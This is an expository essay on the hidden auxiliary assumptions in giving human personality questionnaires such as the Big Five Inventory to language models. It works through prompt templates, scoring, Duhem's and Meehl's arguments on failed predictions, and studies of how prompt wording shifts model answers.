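# Auxiliary assumptions hidden in administering psychological tests to language models

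## How a questionnaire item becomes a score for a language model

A psychological test is a fixed set of questions or tasks that psychologists use to score a trait or an ability. Psychologists wrote these tests for people, but researchers now also give them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They report the scores as measures of traits or abilities such as a model's extraversion or its skill at analogies. Psychologists call the trait or ability that a test targets the construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as a "postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

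Researchers can't observe a psychological construct directly, so they infer it from a score. For a language model, the procedure that produces the score is mostly software. It includes the text around the question, the settings that govern how the model produces its answer, and the code that turns the answer into a number. The whole procedure is called the test harness. Each part of it relies on premises, such as that a model's "5" means strong agreement. Philosophers of science call these premises auxiliary assumptions. They are not part of the theory being tested, but the theory yields no prediction without them. The easiest way to see them is to follow one questionnaire item until it becomes a score.

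### The item and its template

"Is talkative" is the first of the 44 items in the Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire from a 1999 chapter by the psychologists John and Srivastava. The inventory covers five dimensions of personality: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. In the copy reprinted in *Self Report Measures for Love and Compassion Research*, each item completes the phrase "I see myself as someone who...", and the test taker writes a number beside it, from 1 for "disagree strongly" to 5 for "agree strongly". Eight of the items count towards extraversion.

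A language model gets no sheet of paper, only a text input, the prompt. Researchers therefore write a prompt template, a fixed text that goes around every item. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, whose peer-reviewed version bears the title *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, built theirs in three parts: a preamble, the item and a postamble. Filled in for one item, with a one-line self-description in the slot where they put short biographies, it looks like this:

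| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Preamble: persona instruction | "For the following task, respond in a way that matches this description:" |
| Preamble: description | "I am an outgoing person." |
| Preamble: item instruction | "Considering the statement," |
| Item | "I see myself as someone who is talkative" |
| Postamble | "please rate how much you agree on a scale from 1 to 5", then a label for each number |

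The description is the persona: the person that the prompt tells the model to answer as.

### From probabilities to an answer

The model splits the prompt into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. It then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The test uses the probabilities for the position right after the postamble, where the answer belongs.

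Suppose the model gives "5" a probability of 0.50 at that position, "4" 0.30, "3" 0.06, "2" 0.03 and "1" 0.01. (The numbers are invented.) The remaining 0.10 lies on tokens that are not answers at all, such as the first word of a sentence. Dividing each of the five probabilities by their sum, 0.90, gives the response distribution, the probabilities of the permitted answers to one item under one prompt:

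r(k) = P(k | prompt) / [P(1 | prompt) + ... + P(5 | prompt)]

Here r(5) is about 0.56 and r(4) is about 0.33. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) obtain response distributions this way, and multiply the probabilities of successive tokens when an answer symbol is more than one token long.

Most users never see these probabilities, only the text produced from them by a procedure called decoding. A program can pick the most probable token every time, or draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, usually after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened the distribution. An answer extraction rule then converts the output into one of the permitted answers. This is simple when the output is "5", but the rule must also cover ambiguous outputs such as "I do love a chat, so 4 or 5". Serapio-García and colleagues avoided free text by ranking the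 answer options by probability and taking the top one. Where they could not access the probabilities, they restricted the model's output to the listed options.

These decisions affect the score even in the invented case. Picking the most probable answer gives 5. Sampling from the distribution gives 5 a little more than half the time and 4 a third of the time. Recording the mean of the distribution gives 4.39.

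### From answers to a score

The other seven extraversion items go through the same steps. Three of the eight ("Is reserved", "Tends to be quiet" and "Is sometimes shy, inhibited") are reverse-keyed, so agreement indicates lower extraversion. The scoring code replaces each answer x to these items with 6 − x (for example, a 2 becomes a 4) and then averages all eight scores.

Suppose the model answers 5, 2, 4, 4, 1, 4, 2 and 5, in inventory order. Flipping the reverse-keyed answers gives 5, 4, 4, 4, 5, 4, 4 and 5, so the extraversion score is 35/8, or 4.38. A script that left out the flips would return 3.38 from the same answers. Reverse-keyed items also guard against a respondent who agrees with everything. Answering 5 to all eight items gives a score of 3.5 instead of 5.

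Reliability is the degree to which repeated or equivalent measurements give the same score. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, separates three kinds: agreement among the items of one scale (internal consistency), agreement between occasions (test–retest), and, for language models, agreement between prompts that differ in wording but not in meaning (parallel forms). Schwager and colleagues call a shift in answers between such prompts a prompt artifact.

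The usual statistic for internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ² / σₓ²)

where k is the number of items, σᵢ² the variance of item i across respondents and σₓ² the variance of the total score. If the eight items rise and fall together perfectly and with equal variance, the total has 64 times the variance of one item, the sum in the numerator is 8 times that variance, and alpha is 1. If the items are unrelated, the two quantities are equal and alpha is 0.

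Calculating alpha requires many respondents who differ. One model that always returns its most probable answer to one fixed prompt is a single respondent, so every variance is zero and alpha is undefined. To get around this, Serapio-García and colleagues simulated respondents by combining 50 short self-descriptions from a dialogue dataset (one person lives by a lake and owns an upholstery shop) with five item instructions and five postambles, for 1,250 combinations. They treated each combination as one test taker and reused it on every questionnaire so that they could correlate scores across tests.

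Those correlations bear on validity, the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct. If the eight items measure extraversion, the score should correlate strongly with the extraversion score from a different, longer inventory and less strongly with that inventory's agreeableness score. It should also correlate with whatever extraversion correlates with in people, such as frequent good moods. Reliability does not guarantee validity. For example, the script without the flips returns the same wrong score, 3.38, every time it processes those eight answers.

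### The outgoing and the shy persona

Testing even a very simple prediction uses the whole harness. For example, a model given the persona "I am an outgoing person" should score higher on extraversion than the same model given "I am a shy person", with everything else unchanged.

Cronbach and Meehl recommended tests of this sort. If a construct leads psychologists to expect two groups to differ, they can check whether the groups' scores differ. Their example was a scale of attitudes towards the church, which Thurstone and Chave validated by showing that church members and people who did not attend scored differently. If the scores had not differed, Cronbach and Meehl wrote, that would have "seriously challenged the test". They also warned that the difference can be too sharp, because real groups overlap.

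The prediction about the two personas could come true even if the model reacts only to words repeated from the prompt. Item 36 of the inventory is "Is outgoing, sociable", and item 31, which is reverse-scored, is "Is sometimes shy, inhibited". As the outgoing person, such a model would answer 5 to item 36 and 1 to item 31. As the shy person, it would reverse those answers. If it gave a neutral 3 to the other six items both times, its scores would be 3.5 and 2.5. The prediction would hold, although the model had done nothing that deserves to be called extraversion. Richer personas do not remove the problem. To raise extraversion through the prompt, Serapio-García and colleagues added a list of adjectives that included "talkative" and "assertive", which are also the key words of items 1 and 26.

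The scoring key puts the shyness item under extraversion, but the table of facets printed with the inventory gives "shy" as the adjective for self-consciousness, which belongs to neuroticism. Anyone who treats the two personas as the two ends of one scale assumes that this discrepancy does not matter.

So even this prediction follows from a theory of extraversion only when combined with many auxiliary assumptions. If the prediction fails, the failure alone does not show which assumption is false, as Paul Meehl argued about psychology in general.

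### What the researcher has to settle first

Most of the list comes from choices that someone has to make before the first prompt goes out. Published studies make them differently.

- The model, down to the exact version, and whether its developer has trained it to follow instructions or only to continue text.
- The form of the persona. It can be one sentence, a string of adjectives or a biography. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the person by a list of answers already given on a questionnaire, and has the model answer new items consistently with them. The neutral template in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) has no persona.
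- The place of the persona. Chat models usually accept a system prompt, a text that comes ahead of the user's messages. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) puts the persona at the start of it, whereas in *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) the persona sits in the same user message as the items.
- The wording of the instruction and the item. Serapio-García and colleagues keep the phrase "I see myself as someone who"; Schwager and colleagues insert the bare "Is talkative".
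- The symbols, labels and order of the answer options. The scale can run from 1 to 5 or from A to E. Even for the human version the labels vary: the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* page gives the end points as "disagree a lot" and "agree a lot".
- The language. *Plausible but Not Valid* runs its main tests in Lithuanian and translates everything into English for comparison.
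- One item per prompt, or all of them at once. In a single prompt the model's earlier answers become part of the input for the later ones. Serapio-García and colleagues presented items singly for that reason, while *Plausible but Not Valid* lists a questionnaire's items together in their published order.
- The decoding settings and the number of runs.
- The extraction rule, including what to do with a refusal or an answer such as "4 or 5".
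- The arithmetic. Serapio-García and colleagues average the items, and the Wisconsin page sums them. The two agree on who scores higher as long as no answer is missing. If the model refuses one item and the code skips it, a sum drops and an average may not.
- How large a gap between the two personas, over how many runs, will count as "higher".

A person's answers to the inventory on paper also depend on some of these choices, such as the wording and the labels, but the two cases differ in where the respondent comes from.

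### The prompt as instrument and respondent

A psychologist who tests a person assumes that the person had the trait before the test. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) lists the features that personality psychologists usually attribute to a trait. It is internal to the person, fairly stable over time and consistent across situations, it differs between people, and it both influences and summarizes their behavior. Because the person is separate from the form and the trait is assumed to be stable, the psychologist can replace the paper form with a screen, or test again a month later, and still speak of measuring the same person.

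This division does not hold for the outgoing and shy personas, because the outgoing respondent does not exist until the prompt describes one. Schwager and colleagues write that the prompt and the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) together are both the measuring instrument and the respondent. Template authors may divide a prompt into preamble, item and postamble, but the model computes its probabilities from the whole sequence of tokens, and nothing in that computation marks off the part that describes a person from the part that contains the question.

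Changing the wording of a prompt can also change who is answering the test, or in what situation. One of the task instructions that Schwager and colleagues test places the model in a "psychological evaluation". This looks like part of the form, but a shy person might well answer differently in that situation. Their study also includes a persona named Antonia Crockett, a 28-year-old who likes yoga and street photography and sometimes puts off her financial reviews, in five wordings that they treat as equivalent. In one of the rewrites, the postponed reviews have become financial struggles, and she now values human connection above all else. This may describe a warmer and more worried woman, which matters for a test of extraversion because warmth is one of the trait's facets. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify exhaustively that such wordings are equivalent.

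Removing the persona does not separate the prompt from the respondent. The neutral template in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* still begins with a statement that the model is completing a psychometric questionnaire, and the respondent is whatever the weights produce after that statement. Lin's point that "changing the respondent changes what the score could mean" applies here as much as it does to personas.

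Questionnaires sway people too, but psychologists can check the results against other evidence about the same person, such as friends' ratings or behavior at a party. A researcher who wants a second look at the outgoing persona has to write another prompt, for example one that has the model write social media posts as that person, and the new prompt also helps create the respondent. Lin adds that such studies often use the same output both to measure a construct and as the outcome of an experiment. In the running example, the persona is the experimental treatment and the extraversion score is the outcome, so a low score for the outgoing persona could mean that the questionnaire failed to register an outgoing respondent or that the persona sentence never produced one.

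## Why a failed prediction does not say which assumption was false

The French physicist Pierre Duhem also found that a failed prediction in optics can have more than one cause. He claimed that an experiment in physics can never refute a single hypothesis, only a whole group of them. According to *Holism a century ago* (Brenner, 1990), this claim was new when Duhem published it in 1894. He developed it at length in his 1906 book *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*.

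### Duhem on physics

A physicist who doubts a proposition can derive from it that some effect should appear, then run an experiment. Duhem explains in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that if the effect does not appear, the experiment shows only that there is at least one error among the doubted proposition and the many theories the physicist took for granted in deriving the prediction. This differs from a mathematician's proof by contradiction because the physicist never derives the prediction from the doubted proposition alone.

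Duhem describes a failed prediction about polarized light. F. E. Neumann held that the vibration in a polarized ray runs parallel to the plane of polarization. Otto Wiener derived from this that bands of light and dark should appear in a certain arrangement of beams. No bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the intensity of the light, and that the change in a photographic plate indicates that intensity. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's proposition is consistent with the result if the average potential energy measures the intensity instead. Poincaré gave up an assumption about what the measurement registers, much like the assumption that a model's "5" means strong agreement.

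Duhem meant this as a claim about physics. A physiologist who cuts a nerve root to see whether the limb still moves makes a much simpler inference, though Duhem granted that a physiologist who uses a thermometer also relies on the physicist's theories. Software produces every observation in a psychological test of a language model, so such a test is closer to Wiener's experiment than to the nerve experiment.

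Even in physics the claim does not cover every hypothesis. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, points out that enough sightings of a planet off its ellipse would refute Kepler's first law directly, but nobody can derive an orbit from Newton's theory without further assumptions, such as how many planets there are. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, Adams and Leverrier kept Newton's laws and postulated another planet, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune within a degree of the predicted place. Leverrier also postulated a planet, Vulcan, to explain a small drift in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. Einstein's general theory of relativity, which replaced Newton's theory, explained the drift. The two anomalies had looked alike, and astronomers could not deduce from them that the first required changing an auxiliary assumption and the second required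 changing the theory.

Duhem thought that scientists use "good sense" to decide which assumption to reject after a failed prediction, and compared the physicist to a doctor. A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel, but a doctor has to infer where an illness lies from the state of the whole body. A test harness looks more like the watch, since a researcher can replace the template or the extraction rule and leave the rest alone. But the prompt also helps to create the respondent, so a new template may change the respondent too.

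### Quine's wider claim and Grünbaum's objection

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine went much further than Duhem. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he held that statements about the world face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". Duhem had meant a group of physical hypotheses, but Quine meant the whole of science, including mathematics and logic. He argued that anyone can keep any statement by making drastic enough changes elsewhere, even by pleading hallucination or amending a law of logic. He added that people prefer to disturb the whole system as little as possible, so a surprise on Elm Street leads them to revise their beliefs about the houses there and not their physics. Quine later called the 1951 wording "needlessly strong", although Verhaegh, in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism*, denies that this was a change of mind. Writers often combine Duhem's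 and Quine's claims as the "Duhem-Quine thesis", a name that Gillies considers something of a misnomer.

The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum objected in 1960 to the claim that a scientist can always save a hypothesis. Suppose that a theory T and auxiliary assumptions A together imply a result O, but the experiment gives a contrary result, O′. It follows that T or A is false. But saving T also requires a new set of assumptions R such that T and R together imply O′, and logic does not guarantee that a worthwhile R exists. A worthless R is always available, such as "if T is true, then O′ happens". If the claim allows an R of this kind, it is trivial. If it requires a substantial R, it remains unproved until someone produces one for the case at hand, as Leverrier did for Uranus but not for Mercury.

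Ariew, in *Duhem thesis*, replies that the position Grünbaum attacked fits Quine better than Duhem, and Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem's view does not imply that any hypothesis can be saved. Grünbaum also claimed to have a counterexample from the testing of physical geometry, but Millman (1990), in *Falsification and Grünbaum's Duhemian theses*, judges it unsuccessful. The argument about failed persona tests requires only Duhem's smaller claim, which the objection does not refute. But the objection does require a researcher who blames the harness to identify an R, here a specific fault in the template, settings or code that would have produced the observed scores.

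### Meehl's version for psychology

Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist, put the argument in a form that suits psychological tests. Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, starts from the premises that a researcher needs in order to derive a prediction:

- T, the theory under test.
- A₁, A₂ and so on, the auxiliary theories. Some are about the instruments and some are about the mind.
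- Cp, the ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") clause, the premise that nothing left out of the derivation works systematically against the predicted effect.
- Cn, the conditions: the researcher did what the report of the study describes.

With a dot for "and", the derivation is

(T · A₁ · A₂ · Cp · Cn) → (O₁ ⊃ O₂)

The part on the right means "if we observe O₁, we will observe O₂". Now suppose that the researcher observes O₁ without O₂. The conditional on the right is false, so the premises on the left cannot all be true:

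not T, or not A₁, or not A₂, or not Cp, or not Cn

A failed prediction shows that T, the claim being tested, or at least one of the other premises is false. Several may be false at once, and logic alone cannot show which.

Meehl's formula in *Causal and inferential relations between substantive theory, statistical hypothesis, and observational data* (2003), a handout for a talk, lists assumptions about instruments, called "instrumental auxiliaries", separately from the auxiliary theories. According to an online summary of Meehl's *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), these cover both the means of control, such as giving a treatment and making sure that people comply, and the means of observation, such as a survey. The summary adds that the border between the theory and the two kinds of auxiliary is not always clear.

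### The students who were told they had failed

In Meehl's example, a researcher has a theory about how introverts and extraverts differ in their need for other people under stress. The researcher sorts students with an introversion questionnaire and makes some of them anxious by telling them, falsely, that they got an F on a midquarter exam. All the students then take the Thematic Apperception Test, in which they make up stories about pictures, and the researcher scores the stories for signs of a wish for company.

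The prediction clearly assumes that the false grade makes students anxious and that the stories reveal how much company a person wants at that moment. Meehl thought each of these auxiliary assumptions was arguably as doubtful as the theory itself.

The ceteris paribus clause is just as doubtful. It requires that no sizeable group of students reacts in a way that hides the effect, although statistics can handle random differences between students. A student who usually gets As may not believe the grade, or may be furious at whoever marked the exam, and an angry student may tell less sociable stories. A weak student may not care about the F. The study could therefore fail even if the theory is true and the students are anxious.

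The conditions can go wrong too. A research assistant who favors the theory might unintentionally slant the news about the grade or cut some stories short.

Meehl also describes a looser kind of gap, where the derivation relies on steps nobody has written down. Some of these steps simply rely on the everyday meanings of trait names, for example by assuming that a scale called "social introversion" measures what the theory means by introversion. Meehl recalls that Clark Hull and colleagues did write out the derivations for their 1940 theory of rote learning in symbolic logic, and that the list of required statements was very long even for memorizing nonsense syllables.

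These problems and low statistical power, meaning too few subjects to detect an effect of the expected size, are the first five of ten "obfuscating factors" that Meehl lists. All five tend to make good theories look bad.

### The persona test in the same form

The persona test from the previous section fits this scheme, and the persona corresponds to the false grade. O₁ is the switch from "I am a shy person" to "I am an outgoing person", and O₂ is a higher extraversion score.

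| Meehl's slot | Part of the test | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| T, the theory | None | A model answering as a person has a level of extraversion, and its answers reflect that level |
| Auxiliary theory | Choice of the two personas | "Outgoing" and "shy" lie at opposite ends of extraversion |
| Instrumental auxiliary (control) | Persona sentence and its place in the prompt | One sentence is enough to raise or lower the model's extraversion |
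| Instrumental auxiliary (observation) | Template and item wording | The items mean to the model what they mean to people |
| Instrumental auxiliary (observation) | Option symbols, labels and order | A "5" expresses strong agreement, not a preference for a symbol or a position |
| Instrumental auxiliary (observation) | Decoding settings and number of runs | The recorded answers represent the response distribution |
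| Instrumental auxiliary (observation) | Answer extraction and scoring code | The rule recovers the answer that the model gave, and the code flips the reverse-keyed items |
| Ceteris paribus clause | Everything else that the persona changes | No side effect of the persona works against the predicted difference |
| Conditions | Model version and the prompts as sent | The researcher ran the stated model on the stated prompts |

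The ceteris paribus row is the hardest to check. Suppose the shy persona makes the model polite, and the politeness leads it to answer 5 to every item. Its score is then 3.5, because some items are reverse-keyed, and an outgoing persona that answers accurately and scores 3.4 comes out lower. This is the same kind of failure as the angry A student. The conditions can also fail because of a simple bug, such as one that leaves the persona slot empty in both prompts.

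The row for the persona sentence shows that the border between theory and instrument can be blurred. If the sentence changes nothing, a defender of T will say that one line was too weak a treatment, and a sceptic will answer that a model with no extraversion to raise would behave the same way.

### Eight assumptions at 90 percent

The table lists eight assumptions below T. Suppose a researcher is 90 percent sure of each, and the assumptions are independent, meaning that the truth of one does not affect the probability of another. The probability that all eight are true is then 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent, so the researcher should expect at least one to be false in more than half of such studies. With only five assumptions, the probability that all are true would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. To be 90 percent sure of all eight together, the researcher would have to be about 98.7 percent sure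 of each.

These figures do not give the chance that the prediction fails, since the prediction can succeed even if an assumption is false. They also do not show how much of a failure to attribute to T, which depends partly on how plausible T was beforehand.

Meehl did a similar calculation for a theory that is entirely true. He gave each of the two auxiliaries a probability of .85, the ceteris paribus clause .80 and the conditions .90, and the study a .96 chance of detecting the effect if all of these hold. The product is .50, so on these assumptions a true theory fails half of its tests. Meehl printed the result as .59, which leaves out one of the .85s.

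Independence is a strong assumption. If the eight assumptions are always true or false together, their joint probability is 90 percent. If no two are ever false at once, their 10 percent chances of being false add up to 80 percent, which leaves a joint probability of 20 percent. For five assumptions, the range is 50 to 90 percent.

In a test harness, shared causes probably raise the probability that all the assumptions hold. For example, a model trained only to continue text may not treat the prompt as a questionnaire, and then the assumptions about items, options and extraction may all fail together. Suppose there is an 8 percent chance of this, and that it would make five assumptions false at once. Each of the five can still be 90 percent likely overall if it holds about 97.8 percent of the time when the model does treat the prompt as a questionnaire. The joint probability is then 0.92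 × 0.978⁵, or about 82 percent, instead of the 59 percent it would be if the assumptions were independent. A false assumption is therefore less likely, but when something does go wrong, repairing one part of the harness may not restore the predicted effect.

Ten studies that use the same template all assume that the template works. If it does not, all ten can fail for that reason, and together they provide little more evidence than one failure would.

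The 90 percent figure is open to dispute, and Meehl doubted that a reviewer could put any number on the probability of a particular auxiliary assumption. The product only illustrates how quickly moderate doubts about each assumption accumulate.

### When the prediction comes true

A successful prediction depends on the same premises, but less can be deduced from it. Meehl's handout sets out the four basic inferences from "if p, then q". Arguing from "not q" to "not p" is valid, so a failed prediction proves that at least one premise is false, though not which one. Arguing from "q" to "p" is invalid, so a successful prediction does not prove that any premise is true.

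In Meehl's scheme, a successful prediction can still count as evidence, provided the result would be improbable without the theory. An artifact of the harness can make it probable. The word-matching model from the previous section, which scored 3.5 and 2.5, is one example. Answer extraction can have the same effect. Suppose the model rates every item 3 under both personas, but the outgoing persona makes it chatty, so it writes "3 out of 5" where the shy persona writes "3". A rule that takes the last digit in the output records a 5 for every outgoing answer. The scores are then 3.5 and 3.0, in the predicted order, for reasons unrelated to the theory.

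The last of Meehl's ten factors can help or harm a theory. Meehl complains that researchers cite studies in which a questionnaire correlated about .40 with the trait it is supposed to measure, call the questionnaire valid, and don't mention the number again. A correlation of .40 means that the trait accounts for 16 percent of the variation in scores. If the questionnaire's reliability is .80, then on the textbook definition 80 percent of the variation is repeatable, so four-fifths of the repeatable variation comes from something other than the trait. (Meehl squares the reliability as well and gets three-quarters.) A researcher who gives the questionnaire to a language model has even less evidence that it measures the trait, because the .40 came from people.

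Using the extraversion score as both measure and outcome is also a problem when the prediction succeeds. A higher score for the outgoing persona seems to show both that the inventory works on a model and that the model has extraversion to measure. Cronbach and Meehl argued in 1955 that researchers can sometimes test an instrument and a theory together, but Meehl later wrote that most experiments lack a rich enough set of connected findings to support this.

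### Why "higher" is a weak prediction

The persona test predicts only a direction. Meehl (1967) observed that better experiments make tests harder for a theory to pass in physics but usually easier in psychology. General relativity predicted that Mercury's orbit would drift by 42.89 seconds of arc per century. The measured value was 41.24 ± 2.09, and a more precise measurement could have exposed an error in the theory. When a theory predicts only that one group will score higher than another, more data make it easier to detect any difference, including one with a different cause.

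In the social sciences, there is nearly always a difference. In 1966 Meehl and David Lykken compared 45 facts about 57,000 Minnesota high school seniors, from their fathers' occupations to their hobbies, two at a time. Of the 990 pairs, 92 percent showed a statistically significant relation, meaning one too strong to attribute to sampling chance. Meehl called this background of real but irrelevant relations the "crud factor". It is the sixth obfuscating factor, and the first of four that make poor theories look better. The other three are unpublished pilot studies, researchers who don't submit null results, and editors who don't want them.

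To see how much the crud factor could help a worthless theory, Meehl imagined psychologists who pair theories with variables at random and guess the direction of the relation. With an average correlation of .30 and 37 people in each group, about one prediction in three succeeds. Meehl then took a somewhat higher correlation of .40, on the grounds that researchers drop unpromising pairs after a pilot study, and assumed that every success reaches print but only about a quarter of the failures do. On these figures 74 percent of the published tests of a worthless theory are successes. For the true theory that fails half its tests, the figure is 79 percent. (Meehl's own figure, with the .85 missing, was 84.)

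Meehl exempted pure experiments from the crud factor, and the persona test qualifies because the researcher assigns the personas. But the exemption helps less than it might seem to, because the whole prompt affects the answer probabilities. Two different personas will therefore almost never produce exactly the same average answer, and with enough runs a researcher can detect a very small gap. A random guess about which average is higher would then be right half the time, and a common-sense guess would be right more often, especially when the word "outgoing" appears in both the persona and the questionnaire.

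A successful directional prediction gives a theory little support, and a failed one can be blamed on the auxiliary assumptions. Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, thought this was part of why theories in "soft" psychology are seldom refuted or confirmed and instead fade away as people lose interest.

Meehl's remedy was a theory strong enough to predict a number or a narrow range. The gap between the two personas can be anywhere from −4 to 4. A prediction of "higher" allows half of that range, while a prediction that the gap will be between 2.0 and 2.5 allows one-sixteenth. The word-matching model, with its gap of 1.0, passes the directional test but fails the narrow one. The theory in the table doesn't predict the size of the gap, so a researcher would have to strengthen it before using the narrow test.

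## The wording of the prompt around the test item

A prediction that the outgoing persona will outscore the shy one by 2.0 to 2.5 points assumes that the gap does not depend on who wrote the template. Two researchers can ask the same question in different words, and a person would answer both in much the same way. Tests of language models usually assume something similar: prompts that mean the same to a person pose the same question to the model. If r is the response distribution and p and p′ are two such prompts, then

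r(k | p) = r(k | p′) for every answer option k

The assumption that wording has no effect on answers is false even of people. Survey researchers sometimes give different wordings to random halves of a sample to see how much the wording matters. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) describes this practice alongside a similar sensitivity in simulated respondents. A weaker assumption is enough for a researcher, that a change of wording moves the answers much less than a change in the trait does. Even this is false of some models. Lin describes a study by Oh and Demberg in which GPT models' moral judgments changed when "Respond with one word only." became "Can you respond with one word only?"

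### Where equivalent prompts can differ

The assumption covers several parts of the prompt, and it can hold for one part and fail for another.

- The task instruction tells the model what to do with the item. *Plausible but Not Valid* asks models to use the full scale and not to make their answers socially desirable, because several models in pilot runs otherwise drifted to the middle of the scale. Lin points out a trade-off here: a vague instruction can lead the model to do some other task, and a very specific one may measure only how well the model follows instructions.
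- The persona wording can change while the person stays the same.
- The item wording can change too. Schwager and colleagues use "Has a lot to say" and "Is often chatting" as paraphrases of "Is talkative". A quiet person with strong opinions might agree only with "Has a lot to say".
- The same text can sit in the system prompt or in a user message.
- Earlier questions and answers may or may not remain in the prompt.

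### Five personas and 625 prompts

A study that varies one part of the prompt can show that the answers change, but not whether the change is large compared with the effect of the persona. Schwager and colleagues varied both the prompt and the persona in one experiment. They took five personas from Nemotron, a public collection of synthetic descriptions of people, and prepared five variants each of the persona wording, task instruction, item wording and option symbols (such as 1–5 or A–E). Combining all the variants gives 5⁴ = 625 prompts for each persona and item, or 3,125 for each item across the five personas.

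They ran this design on 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral and Gemma families. The models had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The questionnaires were the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, which covers Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

To compare two response distributions, the study uses the 1-Wasserstein distance. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the number of scale steps it moves. For example, suppose two wordings of one question give these invented distributions:

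| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Wording B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Turning A into B takes three moves of one step each: 0.2 from 5 to 4, 0.3 from 4 to 3, and 0.1 from 3 to 2. The distance is therefore 0.6. The mean answer also falls by 0.6, from 4.1 to 3.5, but the two measures can differ. A model that always answers 3 and a model that answers 1 half the time and 5 half the time have the same mean, but the distance between them is 2.

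Schwager and colleagues averaged this distance over all pairs of the 625 prompts, and then over personas and items. On the Big Five Inventory, the average ranged from 0.50 scale steps in Ministral-3-3B to 1.05 in Qwen3-0.6B, out of a possible 4. The average fell as model size increased in the Llama family, from 0.82 to 0.58, and mostly fell in the Qwen family, but in the Ministral and Gemma families the smallest model had the lowest average. Of the 13 models, 12 had a higher average on the Short Dark Triad than on the Big Five Inventory.

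The study also varied one component at a time. In most models, changing the instructions or the option symbols shifted the answers more than paraphrasing the persona or the item. Instructions had the largest effect on Qwen models, and option symbols had the largest effect on Llama models.

These are distances for single items, and their effect on a trait score depends on the direction in which the answers move. Suppose a new instruction moves every answer by half a point. If every answer rises, the extraversion score rises by only (5 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5)/8, or about 0.13, because three of the eight items are reverse-keyed. If every answer moves towards the outgoing end, the score rises by the full 0.5.

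### The artifact share of explained variation

Schwager and colleagues then worked out how much of the variation in answers to an item comes from each component. Let d be the distance between two of the N = 3,125 response distributions. The total variation is

SS_T = (1/N) × the sum of d² over all pairs

For a component such as the instruction, they calculate the same quantity within each group of 625 prompts that share an instruction, and add up the five results to get SS_W. The share of variation that the instruction explains is

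R² = (SS_T − SS_W) / SS_T

R² would be 1 if the instruction alone determined the answers, because prompts with the same instruction would then give identical distributions and SS_W would be 0. R² would be close to 0 if the instruction made no difference.

The artifact share of explained variation (ASV) compares the four components that should not matter with the one that should:

ASV = (sum of R² for the four wording and symbol components) / (that sum + R² for the persona)

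Suppose the persona explains 0.20 of the variation, the instruction 0.15, the option symbols 0.10, the item wording 0.03 and the persona wording 0.02. The last four sum to 0.30 and all five sum to 0.50, so the ASV is 0.30/0.50, or 60 percent.

For most models and most Big Five items, the share was above 50 percent. The persona explained more in larger models, but some items stayed above 50 percent even at 14 billion parameters. On the Short Dark Triad, the median item's share was 80 to 100 percent in most models.

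The ASV can exceed 50 percent even when the persona matters more than any single choice of wording, because the numerator adds up four components and the persona is only one. If all five explained the same amount, the ASV would be 80 percent. In the invented example, the ASV is 60 percent although the persona matters more than any one wording choice.

The test of the outgoing and shy personas uses one template for both, so the template changes the gap between their scores only if it affects one persona more than the other. Statisticians call this an interaction, and the ASV leaves interactions out. They may be large, since Schwager and colleagues report that much of the variation remains unexplained and attribute it to interactions between components. None of this unexplained variation is sampling noise, because they calculated the probabilities directly. So a high ASV is mainly a reason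 to distrust a statement such as "this model scores 4.1 on extraversion", or a comparison of two studies that used different templates.

### Why the smallest models can look robust

Some components barely changed the answers of the smallest models, such as Llama-3.2-1B. The persona also explained almost none of the variation in these models' answers, and Schwager and colleagues conclude that the models fail to process parts of the prompt. A researcher who looked only at those components might mistake this for robustness.

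A model that ignores the item and always answers 3 passes any test with paraphrases, because it gives the same answer to "Is talkative" and "Has a lot to say". It also answers 3 to "Tends to be quiet", although a talkative person would disagree with that item. To show robustness, a researcher needs to find that answers change little when the meaning stays the same and a lot when the meaning changes. Llama-3.2-1B was not stable overall. Its average distance of 0.82 was the second highest of the 13 models, largely because it reacted to the option symbols.

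### The auxiliary assumptions of the artifact study

The conclusion that wording often outweighs the persona also rests on auxiliary assumptions, such as the equivalence of the variants. One of the five instructions explains the task with the example "someone who likes to spend time with others", which is almost an extraversion item and may influence the answers to the real ones. The instructions also differ slightly in what the model has to rate, such as how far it agrees with a statement or how accurately the statement describes it. Schwager and colleagues reply that the variants whose equivalence is most open to dispute, the paraphrases of personas and items, moved the answers least in most cases. This reply is convincing for option symbols, which have nothing to do with personality, but weaker for the instructions, which they consider equivalent almost by definition.

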